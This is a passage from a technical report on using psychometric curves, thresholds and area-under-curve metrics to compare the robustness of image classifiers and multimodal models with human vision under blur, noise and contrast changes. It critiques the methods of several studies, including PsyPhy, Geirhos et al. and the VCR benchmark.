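Psychologists usually fit a parametric curve, such as a logistic or a Weibull, with a chance level γ and a lapse rate λ. Fitting finds the midpoint and steepness that make the observed numbers of right answers most probable. In the example, a logistic curve on a logarithmic axis, with γ = 1/16 and λ = 0.05, has its 50% threshold at σ = 3.6. At its steepest, the curve falls by 44 percentage points per doubling of σ.

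If the tester leaves out the lapse rate, the curve has to start at 100%. The threshold barely changes, to 3.5, but the slope at the steepest point drops to 38 points per doubling. The errors at mild blur make the curve start falling too early, so it has to be shallower to pass near the later points. The tester can avoid this by setting λ from the classifier's errors on clean images.

A logistic curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, while a Weibull curve on a logarithmic axis approaches one limit faster than the other. Both can only fall as the perturbation grows. If accuracy went from 90% to 50%, back up to 70% and then down to 30%, either curve would pass smoothly between the middle two points, and a reader who saw only the curve would miss the recovery.

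RichardWebster and colleagues instead used a sliding average in PsyPhy, replacing the accuracy at each of their 200 levels with the mean of 15 neighbouring levels. This method doesn't assume that accuracy falls, so a broad dip and recovery stays visible, but a narrow one almost disappears. For example, a drop from 90% to 30% at a single level lowers the average by only 4 percentage points.

The sliding average also makes sudden failures look gradual. In a sweep of 200 log-spaced levels from σ = 0.1 to σ = 10, the fifteen-level window spans a factor of about 1.4 in σ. If every image failed at exactly σ = 3, the smoothed curve would slope down from about 2.5 to 3.5. Where the window extends past either end of the sweep, RichardWebster and colleagues filled it with copies of the end value. The last level therefore supplies eight of the fifteen values in its own average, so an odd result there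 has a large effect on that average.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* estimated how much visual information each altered picture had lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study sorted the pictures into 40 bins by this estimate and calculated the accuracy in each bin. It then fitted a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, which can bend anywhere but never rise. The curve started at the accuracy on clean pictures.

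The spline can fit shapes that a logistic curve can't, such as a long plateau followed by two separate drops. But it can't show accuracy recovering, and would probably smooth the 50% and 70% in the earlier example into a nearly flat stretch around 60%. It also fills in gaps in the data. With one kind of noise, the test pictures covered only 59% of the scale and mostly missed the small changes, so the spline joined the accuracy on clean pictures to the first bins with enough pictures. According to the study, this should have little effect on the area under the curve. That is reasonable if accuracy barely changes over the gap, but a threshold inside the gap would be a guess.

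Whichever line the tester chooses, plotting the unsmoothed points with it lets readers see what it has smoothed away.

### What slope means when answers never vary

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same image, and each image has a failure level below which the model always recognises it and above which it never does. The curve shows the share of images that haven't failed at each level. In the example, 16 images fail by σ = 1, 24 between 1 and 2, 68 between 2 and 4, and 68 between 4 and 8. The model still recognises the remaining 24 at σ = 8. The 50% threshold is the median failure level, and the curve is steepest where the most images fail close together.

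The slope therefore describes how much the failure level varies among the images. The curve would drop abruptly if all 200 images failed at σ = 4 and decline gradually if their failure levels were spread from 1 to 16, but the model would be equally consistent in both cases. Replacing a mixture of near and distant pedestrians with pedestrians of one height in the image would probably make the same model's blur curve steeper, because their failure levels would be more alike.

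This reading is wrong when a model fails on an image at one level but recognises it again at a later one. Suppose a model recognises all of 100 images at level 1 and gets 20 wrong at level 2. At level 3, it recognises those 20 again but gets a different 20 wrong. Accuracy is 80% at levels 2 and 3, so the curve is flat between them and doesn't show that only 60 images were recognised at all three levels.

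Some recoveries are likely even if blur never makes a picture clearer. A classifier may give nearly every heavily blurred picture the same label, such as "cloud". It could then misclassify a photograph of a cloud at moderate blur but label it correctly at strong blur. With sixteen equally common categories, labelling every picture "cloud" would give an accuracy of 1/16, the same as guessing. Other recoveries occur because a higher level on the axis is not always a stronger distortion. For example, Becker and colleagues found elastic distortion to be milder at level 3 than at level 2.

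Starting from preferred views, as PsyPhy does, doesn't prevent recovery, because the network's response can still fall below the point of failure and then climb part of the way back. A tester who keeps the answers for every image can count the recoveries and plot a second curve showing the share of images that haven't failed at any level up to that point. This second curve is more relevant if a system has to work throughout a range of conditions.

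Some models vary from trial to trial, such as networks that randomly switch off units and language models that choose their words partly at random. The slopes of their curves reflect both variation between images and variation between trials. Testing each image several times would separate the two.

### How far to trust a point

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At an accuracy of 50%, it is 7 percentage points either way with 200 images, 3 points with 1,000, and 15 points with the 40 rendered objects in PsyPhy. The margin shows how much the accuracy could change with a different sample of images of the same kind, since a deterministic model gives the same answers each time it is tested on the same images.

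Uncertainty in the measured accuracy affects the threshold more than the choice of line does. If the accuracy at σ = 4 were 39% instead of 46%, logarithmic interpolation would give a threshold of 3.3, and at 53% it would give 4.2. The methods compared above gave values from 3.5 to 3.8. Reporting a threshold of 3.69 from 200 images would therefore greatly overstate its precision.

The points also depend on one another if the tester uses the same images at every level, because a sample with many small or badly lit objects lowers the whole curve. If every image that fails at one level also fails at all harder levels, the sampling errors at σ = 2 and σ = 4 in the example have a correlation of 0.46. For two neighbouring levels with accuracies of 50% and 48%, the correlation is 0.96, so the second point adds almost no information.

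Standard fitting software usually treats every answer as independent. For 200 images, each shown at 200 levels, it would report the precision of 40,000 separate trials. Doubling the number of levels would shrink the reported margin of error by about 30%, even with no new images.

The tester can estimate the uncertainty in the threshold by resampling whole images, a form of the bootstrap. The tester makes a table with a row for each image and a column for each level. For a set of 200 images, the program draws 200 rows at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the curve and its threshold, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the thresholds gives the interval. If several images show the same object or come from the same video, the program should draw whole objects or videos, because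 those images tend to fail together.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness* partly avoids the problem by drawing a random image and a random corruption strength for each test. Different bins then contain mostly different images, so their errors are nearly independent. But the tester cannot follow one image through the sweep to see whether the model fails on it and then recovers.

Resampling is also the best way to compare two models tested on the same images. Suppose model A gets 100 of 200 images right at some level and model B gets 90, a gap of 5 points. If the models had been tested on separate images, the margin of error on the gap would be about 10 points, so the gap could easily be luck. Now suppose that both models got 86 images right, only A got another 14 right, and only B got another 4 right. Only those 18 images affect the gap, and its margin of error is 4 points,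 so A's lead is probably real. To get the same benefit for a threshold, the program should draw one set of images in each resample, calculate both models' thresholds from it and record the difference.

The corruption study instead compares curves by checking whether their 83% intervals overlap. It uses 83% because, for two independent estimates with equal uncertainty, intervals at about that level stop overlapping when the difference becomes significant at the usual 5% level. When the models are tested on the same images, this rule is usually too cautious because it ignores the errors they have in common. Overlapping intervals also don't show that two curves are the same, because a small study has wide intervals that can overlap even when the curves differ.

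Simulated observers can also make a result look more certain. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a model of early human vision that judged which of two scatterplots showed the stronger correlation. They created 100 simulated observers, fitted a Weibull curve to each one's answers and took as the threshold the difference in correlation that gave 75% correct answers. They fitted the human answers in the same way so that the thresholds were comparable. The model's intervals were narrower, which Reda and colleagues attribute partly to having more simulated observers than people. However, each simulated observer saw newly generated scatterplots, so the spread between observers did reflect differences in the pictures.

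### Threshold, slope or area?

The area under the curve is the accuracy averaged over the tested range:

A = (1/(b − a)) × ∫ p(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

Here x is the position on the axis, and a and b are the ends of the sweep. If straight lines join the points, the area for the blur example is 0.59 on a logarithmic axis and 0.47 on a linear one. RichardWebster and colleagues compute the area by adding up narrow strips, and recommend the area for comparing different perturbations because it needs no assumption about the shape of the curve. They warn that when a perturbation has no natural limit, as with σ, the area depends on where the tester stops the sweep.

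The area under the curve can always be computed, but a model with 45% accuracy on clean images has no 50% threshold. A threshold can also be ambiguous, since accuracy that falls and then recovers may cross 50% three times. The tester should then report the lowest crossing and mention the others. But a threshold is easier to use because it has the same unit as the axis. An engineer can check whether a camera's blur stays below σ = 3.7, but can't do much with an area of 0.59.

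The report began with two invented classifiers, A and B, tested on increasingly occluded objects. They show how much these summaries can leave out.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the five levels | 62% | 62% |
| Share hidden when accuracy reaches 75% | 44% | 26% |
| Share hidden when accuracy reaches 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Share hidden when accuracy reaches 25% | 59% | Not reached at 80% |

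The 50% thresholds separate the two classifiers little better than the averages do. The slopes differ greatly, but a slope alone doesn't show where a classifier fails. Two thresholds on each curve show both where accuracy falls and how steeply, because they are closer together on a steeper curve. It is sensible to set one at the lowest accuracy the user can accept and the other at a different accuracy.

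When two curves cross, no single number can rank the models for every use. The tester should report the level where they cross, which is 51% hidden for A and B, and how far apart the curves are on either side. An interval for the crossing is also useful, because two nearly parallel curves can cross almost anywhere by chance. In the corruption study, the curves for the transformers DeiT-B and DeiT-S crossed under uniform noise. DeiT-B was more accurate until pictures had lost about 80% of their visual information, then fell well below DeiT-S. DeiT-B did better on one of the study's two indices for comparing models with people, and DeiT-S did better on the other.

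### Testing the metrics themselves

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, set out five mathematical properties that a robustness metric should have and checked three metrics against them. Their metrics measure how much an image's embedding, the list of numbers a network produces to describe the image, changes during a sweep. Here each embedding is a point at distance 1 from the origin. A larger value means less robustness.

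The five properties are:

- The metric lies between 0 and 1.
- It doesn't fall when the tester widens the range of perturbations.
- It is 0 if the embedding never changes.
- It is 1 if some of the perturbed embeddings spread evenly in all directions, so that they add up to zero.
- It stays the same if all the embeddings rotate together.

Two of the metrics use the pair of embeddings that are furthest apart, one measuring by angle and the other by straight-line distance. Both lack the fourth property. For example, three points spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero, but each pair is only 120 degrees apart, so the angle-based metric is 0.75 instead of 1. The third metric, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. It has all five properties and equals 1 for the three points.

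The second property is the most interesting for psychometric curves because the area under the curve lacks it. In the blur example, the area from σ = 2 to σ = 8 is 0.46 on a logarithmic axis. Adding the range from 1 to 2 raises it to 0.59, so the model looks more robust after a wider test, although the 50% threshold stays at 3.7. The metrics of Liu and colleagues have the property because they depend only on the most extreme embeddings, but for the same reason they can't show whether the model performed well at the other levels. A tester who knows how often each level occurs needs an average, and in that case lacking the property is no reason to reject it.

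The area also needs adjusting before it has equivalents of the third and fourth properties. If perturbations never changed a classifier's answers, the area would equal its clean accuracy, and if they reduced it to guessing throughout, the area would equal the chance level. The adjusted area is the area minus the chance level, divided by the clean accuracy minus the chance level. It runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and is 0.60 in the example. Like Nicholson's measure based on half the starting accuracy, it should appear beside the clean accuracy.

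Liu and colleagues tested six networks from the CLIP and DINOv2 families under nine perturbations. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as DivergenceRadius increased, and a line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors. The metric is therefore useful for unlabelled images, although an embedding can shift a long way without changing the predicted label, or shift only slightly and change it.

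They also found that five equally spaced levels gave nearly the final value of DivergenceRadius for JPEG compression, while about 20 were needed when the levels were chosen at random. Equal spacing always includes both ends of the range, where the embeddings are likely to be furthest apart. A psychometric curve needs several levels around the threshold, so five equally spaced levels may not be enough to fit one.

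### Contrast thresholds for multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes pictures as well as text, so a tester can ask it what a picture shows. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) asked eight such models whether a faint pattern was present. Each picture contained random noise filtered to leave only texture of a certain fineness. For each fineness, they used 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8 and 25 wordings of the question, with ten pictures per condition.

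They plotted the share of "yes" answers against contrast and fitted a Weibull curve to each combination of fineness and wording:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

The threshold was the contrast c at which P reaches 50%, which is α × (ln 2)^(1/β). Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so a model with a threshold of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50. Ten answers at a single contrast give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points when P is 50%, but the fit combines 160 contrasts, so it is much more reliable than any one measurement.

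A bigger concern is that the formula has no chance level or lapse rate. It assumes that a model never answers "yes" to a blank picture and always answers "yes" to a strong enough pattern. This was a yes/no task, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will appear to detect fainter patterns. If it answered "yes" to 40% of blank pictures, it would need only a little contrast to reach 50%, and the fitted threshold could be misleadingly low. The test included a contrast of zero, so the tester can measure this tendency. It would be better to show two pictures and ask which one contains the pattern, as Foley and Legge did with two intervals.

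The levels were also too coarse for very sensitive models. With 160 equal steps up to 0.8, the lowest contrast above zero is 0.005. A model that saw every pattern at that contrast could have any sensitivity above 200, and no data would support the value read off the fitted curve. Foley was right 76% of the time at a contrast of 0.0023, though with a different pattern and task. Log-spaced levels would have put more of the test at contrasts low enough to measure such thresholds.

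Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared the models with a standard curve of human sensitivity, which peaks at medium fineness. No model matched both the shape and the level of this curve. The correlation with its shape ranged from 0.31 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL model to 0.86 for the smaller one. LLaVA-1.5 came closest to the human level of sensitivity but had a correlation of only 0.54.

The wording of the question affected the answers, most for the InternVL2.5 models and less for LLaVA-1.5. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report how often answers agreed across wordings, which doesn't show how far the thresholds moved. Agreement isn't evidence of good vision, since a model that always answered "yes" would have perfect agreement. Some of the wordings also differ in meaning, so "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a composition on the image?" could reasonably get different answers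 for the same picture. The range of thresholds across questions with the same meaning would be more useful.

The thresholds were related to performance on ordinary photographs. For two InternVL3 models, removing detail or adding noise reduced classification accuracy most at the spatial scales to which the models were most sensitive. The researchers kept the overall change to the pixels equal, so its size doesn't explain the result. Two models from one family are too few to show that this relationship holds generally.

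### Ducks, rabbits and simulated participants

In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) had an image generator produce 300 pictures from mixtures of "a duck" and "a rabbit". They used five levels for the rabbit's share of the mixture, from 0.3 to 0.7, and six settings for how closely the generator followed the mixture, with ten pictures for each combination. There was no right answer, so they plotted the percentage of "rabbit" answers against the rabbit's share of the mixture. The threshold was the mixture at which that percentage reached 50%.

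Twenty people saw each picture for half a second and chose an animal. The researchers excluded one person for unrealistic responses. The average threshold for the other 19 was between 0.47 and 0.49 in every setting. The threshold for eight ImageNet classifiers was between 0.36 and 0.46, so they switched to "rabbit" at a lower share of rabbit than people did.

Some of this gap may come from the labels. The study used ImageNet's three rabbit labels but only two duck labels, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", which leave out most ducks. A classifier could therefore give a picture of an ordinary duck a low duck score. The gap was smaller with elephants and rabbits, which would fit this explanation.

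Hu and colleagues converted a classifier's duck and rabbit scores for each picture into a probability of "rabbit". They then drew random answers with that probability to simulate 19 human participants, and fitted a logistic curve to each one's answers. If the probability of "rabbit" was 0.9, a simulated participant had a one in ten chance of answering "duck", even though the classifier would choose "rabbit" every time.

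This makes the slope depend on a classifier's confidence as well as its choices. If two classifiers chose the same animal for every picture, one with probabilities near 0.9 and the other near 0.6, their simulated participants would produce a steeper curve for the first. The study found that most classifiers had steeper curves than people and described them as more sensitive, but they may only have been more confident. Plotting the classifiers' actual choices would avoid this problem, because the slope would then reflect differences among the ten pictures at each level.

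The simulated participants also all saw the same 300 pictures. Their spread comes from the random draws, so simulating a thousand participants would make the intervals very narrow without testing any more pictures. The printed intervals for the slopes can't be used to judge the difference between people and classifiers, because the estimated slope for people lies outside its own 95% interval at five of the six settings.

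Hu and colleagues checked the shape of the curves with the deviance, which measures how much less probable the answers are under the fitted curve than under a model that matches every point exactly. With five levels and three fitted values, the deviance should average about 2 if the shape is right, and exceed 5.99 only one time in twenty. They averaged the deviance over the 19 participants for each of 54 combinations of observer and setting. Only one average, 6.01 for AlexNet, exceeded 5.99, and they judged the fits acceptable.

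But 5.99 is the limit for a single participant, and averages vary much less. The average of 19 independent values should exceed about 2.8 only one time in twenty. By that standard, which is approximate with so few pictures per level, 15 of the 54 averages are too high, including four of the six for people. The logistic shape may be wrong, or a few pictures may have looked much more like a rabbit than expected from their mixture, which would raise every participant's deviance. Resampling the pictures would show how much of the misfit comes from a few of them.

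## Comparing machine curves with human curves

The contrast test and the duck-and-rabbit test both compared models with people, and in both the result depended partly on how the researchers posed the question. A difference in vision is a safe explanation for a gap between a human curve and a machine curve only if the person and the program did the same task. Readers who see both curves on one plot will naturally assume that explanation.

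### What has to match

If people choose among three answers and a network among 1,000, guessing gives people an accuracy of 33% and the network 0.1%. A tester can correct an accuracy p for the chance level γ by calculating (p − γ)/(1 − γ), which puts guessing at 0 and perfect accuracy at 1. The correction doesn't make the two tasks equally hard, though. Someone who makes out four legs and a tail can pick "dog" from "dog", "kettle" and "lorry", but can't pick the right breed from a list that includes over a hundred breeds of dog.

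People can work out more of a picture the longer they look at it. Most of the networks in these studies pass signals in one direction, from image to label, while the brain also sends signals back to earlier stages. Researchers limit this feedback by showing the picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a mask, a patch of random noise that interrupts further processing.

The observers should also be equally familiar with the perturbation. A network may have trained on thousands of noisy pictures, whereas most people have never seen the kind of noise a program adds.

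Finally, people and machines should see the same images, and the strengths of neither should determine which images the test includes. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) illustrates this with a 2016 study by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. The drop in accuracy at that last step, called the recognition gap, averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machine vision algorithms on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features the models lack.

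In later work with crops chosen by a machine, a network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. The two studies chose their crops differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and that difference alone could produce the reversal. Ullman and colleagues picked the step at which people's accuracy fell most. If a network's accuracy on the same photograph falls two steps earlier, it will barely change at the chosen step, even if its curve is just as steep.

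### Three choices against a thousand

RichardWebster and colleagues added human results to PsyPhy's plots as single dots. They tested 24 people, or 21 for contrast, and showed each sample picture for 50 milliseconds. Each person gave five answers per perturbation, all at one fixed level. People and networks both had two options in the matching task, but in the labelling task people had three and the networks had 1,000.

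Without a correction for chance, a person with 60% accuracy in the three-option labelling task appears to be 20 points ahead of a network with 40%, though both are 40% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. The researchers could have avoided most of this problem by limiting the networks to the same three options and taking the highest-scoring label.

Each dot is based on about 120 answers, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points at an accuracy of 50%. Estimating a threshold or a slope also requires more than one level.

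The photographs favoured VGG-16, because RichardWebster and colleagues drew them at random from its preferred views. The other networks' curves started from different photographs.

People did better than the networks in most of the eleven comparisons, and only two showed any real similarity between people and networks. The networks did better when contrast fell and when brightness rose, where VGG-19 led people by about 9 points. The low-contrast result is more surprising because people had the easier set of answers. The short viewing time may explain it, since people need more contrast to recognise something they see for only 50 milliseconds.

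In the face study, Richard Webster and colleagues tested 14 people. Each person saw a face for 50 milliseconds if it was a photograph or 200 milliseconds if it was computer-generated, followed by half a second of noise. They then chose the most similar face from a set of three. The plots put chance at zero to account for the different odds of guessing correctly. But the programs had to find the right face in a gallery of up to 1,000 and also pass a match threshold, while people only had to pick the best of three.

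People did well on the photographs and badly on the computer-generated faces, which looked more alike. Their scores partly reflect the choice of faces, because the researchers chose each set so that people would make some mistakes. They grouped the faces by gender, and the computer-generated ones also by ethnicity. Easier sets would have raised the human scores without changing the programs' curves. Each person also did only three trials per level, so each dot for human accuracy is based on 42 answers and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Richard Webster and colleagues see hints of similar behaviour in people and programs under blur and low contrast, but dots this uncertain could fit quite different curves.

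### Sixteen categories for people and networks

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) had people and networks choose from the same sixteen categories, such as dog, car and chair. Participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds and a noise mask for another 200, then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Nobody saw the same picture twice. Five people took part in each of the contrast and noise experiments. Each experiment tested eight levels and collected 800 human answers per level, enough to draw a curve.

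In the noise experiment, the program added a random amount to every pixel, up to a limit called the noise width. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

| | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no noise | 80.5% | 89.9% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy at noise width 0.1 | 75.1% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 19.3% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy kept | 93% | 45% | 37% | 20% |

VGG-16 was 9 points ahead of people on the clean pictures and 31 points behind with a little noise.

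Contrast produced smaller differences. At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were right on 91% to 94% of pictures and AlexNet on 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 still got 17.5% right, while people and the other two networks were at chance level.

The kinds of mistakes also differed. Geirhos and colleagues used the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i, to measure how evenly each observer used the sixteen categories. It is 4 bits if the observer uses all sixteen equally and 0 if every answer is the same. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, entropy fell almost to 0 at noise widths of 0.6 and above because they labelled nearly every picture "bottle". An accuracy curve can't show this, since an observer who always answers "bottle" is right as often as one who guesses at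 random.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation and 82,880 human trials. The networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, did about as well as people when the colours changed. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better under blur, uniform noise and rotation. The low-contrast result is the opposite of PsyPhy's, and the longer viewing time could explain the difference.

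To turn 1,000 labels into sixteen categories, the researchers added up a network's scores for all the labels in each category and took the highest total. This favours categories with many labels. A network that scored every label equally, at 0.001, would give "dog" a total of over 0.1 and most other categories far less. The method may partly explain why the networks were biased towards "dog" and "bird" on some degraded pictures, but it can't explain why ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle", a category with few labels. Averaging the scores in each category would remove the advantage.

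### Practice with the perturbation

The 2018 study also trained networks on degraded pictures from the start. A ResNet-50 trained on uniform noise beat people when the test used the same noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to people. But a ResNet-50 trained on it did no better than guessing on pictures with uniform noise.

A network can therefore score far above or far below the human curve, depending on whether it was trained on that exact perturbation. The participants in the 2017 study had about ten minutes of practice, mostly to learn the task, and would probably have improved too with thousands of noisy pictures to practise on. If a network beats people after training on a perturbation, the result shows that the task can be learned, but it is weaker evidence of robustness than doing well without that training. For models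 trained on huge collections from the web, testers often can't tell which kinds of blur and noise the training pictures contained.

### Visually-continuous corruption robustness

These curves can show whether people or a network cope better with blur, but not whether the network copes better with blur than with noise, because a blur σ of 4 pixels and a noise width of 0.1 have no common unit. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* places every perturbation on one axis, based on how much visual information remains in the image, and calls the resulting measure visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR).

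The axis uses a quality metric called visual information fidelity (VIF), which compares a damaged picture with its original. VIF separates both pictures into patterns of different sizes. It treats the damage as a weakening of these patterns plus added noise, and treats human vision as a further source of noise. From this it estimates how much information a person could extract from each picture, and divides the amount for the damaged picture by the amount for the original. The position on the axis is then:

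Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF)

Δv ranges from 0 for an untouched picture to 1 for one with no visual information left. In the study's examples, a barely visible layer of frost gives 0.005 and heavier layers give 0.71 and 0.96. VIF can exceed 1 if a change makes the picture clearer, and the formula then sets Δv to 0.

The same setting does different amounts of damage to different pictures, so the program can't choose Δv in advance. It draws a random photograph and a random strength, applies the corruption, and then calculates Δv. For each corruption it makes 50,000 such pictures, sorts them into 40 bins and fits the monotone spline described earlier. The VCR score is the area under this curve:

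R = ∫ s(v) dv, from v = 0 to v = 1

Here s(v) is the fitted accuracy when Δv equals v. Every level of damage counts equally, however often it occurs in the test pictures or in the world. Other weights may suit some uses, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

They also calculate a second version that uses prediction consistency instead of accuracy, so it needs no labels. An answer is consistent if it is the same before and after the corruption, even if it is wrong both times.

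### Two indices for comparing a model with people

Suppose s_h is the human curve and s_m is the model's, with areas A_h and A_m. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how nearly the model keeps up with people:

HMRI = 1 − (1/A_h) × ∫ max(0, s_h(v) − s_m(v)) dv

The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how far the model is ahead where it leads:

MRSI = (1/A_m) × ∫ max(0, s_m(v) − s_h(v)) dv

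Both integrals run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, people have an accuracy of 0.9 up to a Δv of 0.8 and 0.4 beyond it, while a model has 0.8 and 0.5 over the same ranges. The areas under the curves are 0.80 for people and 0.74 for the model. People lead by 0.1 over four fifths of the range, so HMRI is 1 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.90. The model leads by 0.1 over the remaining fifth, so MRSI is 0.02/0.74 ≈ 0.03.

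The model's lead on badly damaged pictures doesn't raise its HMRI, so it can't offset errors on clearer ones, which is an advantage over a simple ratio of the areas. Neither index corrects for chance, but the effect is small. A program that guessed among sixteen categories would have an HMRI of 0.08 in this example rather than 0.

An HMRI of 1 is hard to reach because the model's curve must never fall below the human one. Even if a model and people were equally robust, random variation in the two measured curves would put the model's below the human one at some levels and above it at others, so its HMRI would be slightly below 1 and its MRSI slightly above 0. The researchers could measure this effect by splitting the participants into two groups and calculating the indices for one group against the other.

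### What the VCR study found

The researchers collected answers from 7,718 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They used the sixteen categories, the 200-millisecond display and the noise mask from the earlier experiments. The 14 corruptions included four kinds of noise, several kinds of blur, frost, and changes in brightness and colour. Participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on the originals.

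That is only about nine corrupted pictures per person, so no single participant can distort the average much. But Geirhos and colleagues preferred a laboratory because researchers can't fully control the screen, the viewing angle or the participant's attention online. Viewing angle matters for blur because blur is harder to notice in a picture that looks smaller. There are also only about 125 answers per bin for each corruption, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points where accuracy is 50%.

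The paper counts 21 models, although its table lists 19. No model matched human accuracy over the whole range for any corruption, and the gap was largest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the models closest to human accuracy were two transformers, DINOv2-giant and DeiT-B, and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem. These three were more accurate than people when Δv exceeded 0.85, where little of the picture remains visible.

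The same three models were more consistent than people at every level of Gaussian noise. The comparison favors the models, because a model gives the same answer to the same picture and so its consistency starts at exactly 1. No participant saw both the original and the corrupted version of a picture, so the human figure is based on answers from different people, who sometimes disagree even about clear pictures. That would explain why every model's curve was above the human curve when there was little noise.

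Further training reduced the gap. A standard ResNet-50's HMRI for glass blur, which resembles the view through frosted glass, rose from 0.57 to 0.77 after it was trained on about 12,000 extra pictures from the VCR program. But these pictures had the same corruptions as the test, and the 2018 results suggest that such gains may not carry over to other corruptions.

The study also checked how much of the axis ImageNet-C covers. This widely used benchmark applies each corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at five fixed strengths. A bin counted as covered if it held at least 20 pictures.

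| Corruption | ImageNet-C | VCR test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many pictures per corruption, so the gaps in its coverage come from its fixed corruption strengths. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no pictures with a Δv below 0.5. Such gaps can change the ranking of models. Of two ResNet-50s trained on different pictures, one had the higher accuracy on ImageNet-C and the other had the larger area under the VCR curve. The researchers call the ImageNet-C result biased, but it may suit a different purpose, since a user who expects heavy noise has little reason to give mild noise half the weight.

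### Where the comparison stands

Early networks were far behind people on noisy and blurred pictures, but later work has found smaller gaps. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) used 14 sets of human data in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. According to the VCR study, testing the whole range of damage reveals a larger remaining gap than the 2021 paper found. With real objects in the way, the best model in the 2024 IRUO study was within three points of people.

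More recent studies test models on faint patterns and ambiguous pictures instead of measuring their accuracy on degraded objects. Models still differed from people in both the contrast test of 2025 and the duck-and-rabbit test of 2026. A model can evidently come close to people at naming objects without responding to these other images as they do.

### How good is a perceptual axis?

A shared axis makes different perturbations comparable and accounts for images that react differently to the same setting. Extra brightness makes a dark photograph clearer but washes out a pale one, so the two belong at different points on the axis. A quality metric defines the axis, so any flaws in the metric also affect the comparison.

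*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 quality metrics with experiments normally done on people. In the contrast detection test, each metric compared a plain grey picture with one that contained a small striped patch. People see stripes of medium width most easily and need more contrast for wider or finer ones. A metric that works like human vision should therefore give the same value to all patches that people can only just see, and higher values at multiples of that contrast. The alignment score is the correlation between the metric's values and those multiples.

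ColorVideoVDP had the best score, 0.89. Its developers had built it on the same model of human sensitivity that the test used as its standard. VIFp had the lowest score of all 34, 0.019. It is a version of VIF that may differ from the one Δv is based on.

This test may be unfair to VIF, which divides by the information in the original picture, because a plain grey picture contains none. Hammou and colleagues also tested how visible the stripes were on top of other stripes or random noise, which is closer to damage in a photograph. VIFp scored 0.30 and 0.38, the fourth lowest both times. None of the metrics reproduced the finding that, at high contrast, people judge wide and fine stripes to have about the same contrast. Equal steps in Δv therefore may not look equal to people, particularly when the perturbations being compared remove detail of different sizes.

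The VCR paper justifies using VIF on the grounds that it agrees closely with people's ratings of picture quality. This is good evidence that VIF measures how bad a picture looks, but a picture can look bad and still be easy to recognise. For example, grainy noise over a large, simple shape spoils the picture without hiding the shape.

Their own human curves are a more direct check on Δv. If Δv captured everything that makes a picture hard for people, the curves for all 14 corruptions would coincide. The curves for the four kinds of noise were similar, as were those for five kinds of blur, but the others began to fall at different values of Δv and with different slopes. So one corruption can be harder for people than another at the same Δv, and a model's lower accuracy on the harder one doesn't necessarily indicate a particular weakness. Plotting the model's accuracy against people's accuracy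 on the same pictures would help, because it uses a direct measure of human difficulty.

VIF is also unsuitable for some perturbations. It compares two pictures position by position, so a photograph shifted a few pixels to the left can score as badly damaged even though it looks the same. The VCR study therefore left out geometric changes, including rotation, where Geirhos and colleagues had found one of the larger gaps between people and networks. It didn't test occlusion either. A patch over a detailed hedge would remove more of the picture's information than one over a smooth white cat, even if the cat were the object to recognise.

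Raised contrast could also be a problem. If VIF scores the change as an improvement, Δv will stay at 0 until clipping removes enough detail to count as damage. The networks in PsyPhy failed quickly as contrast rose, so some of those failures might all be plotted at Δv = 0. Testers who use Δv should also report the original setting.

### Are people the right standard?

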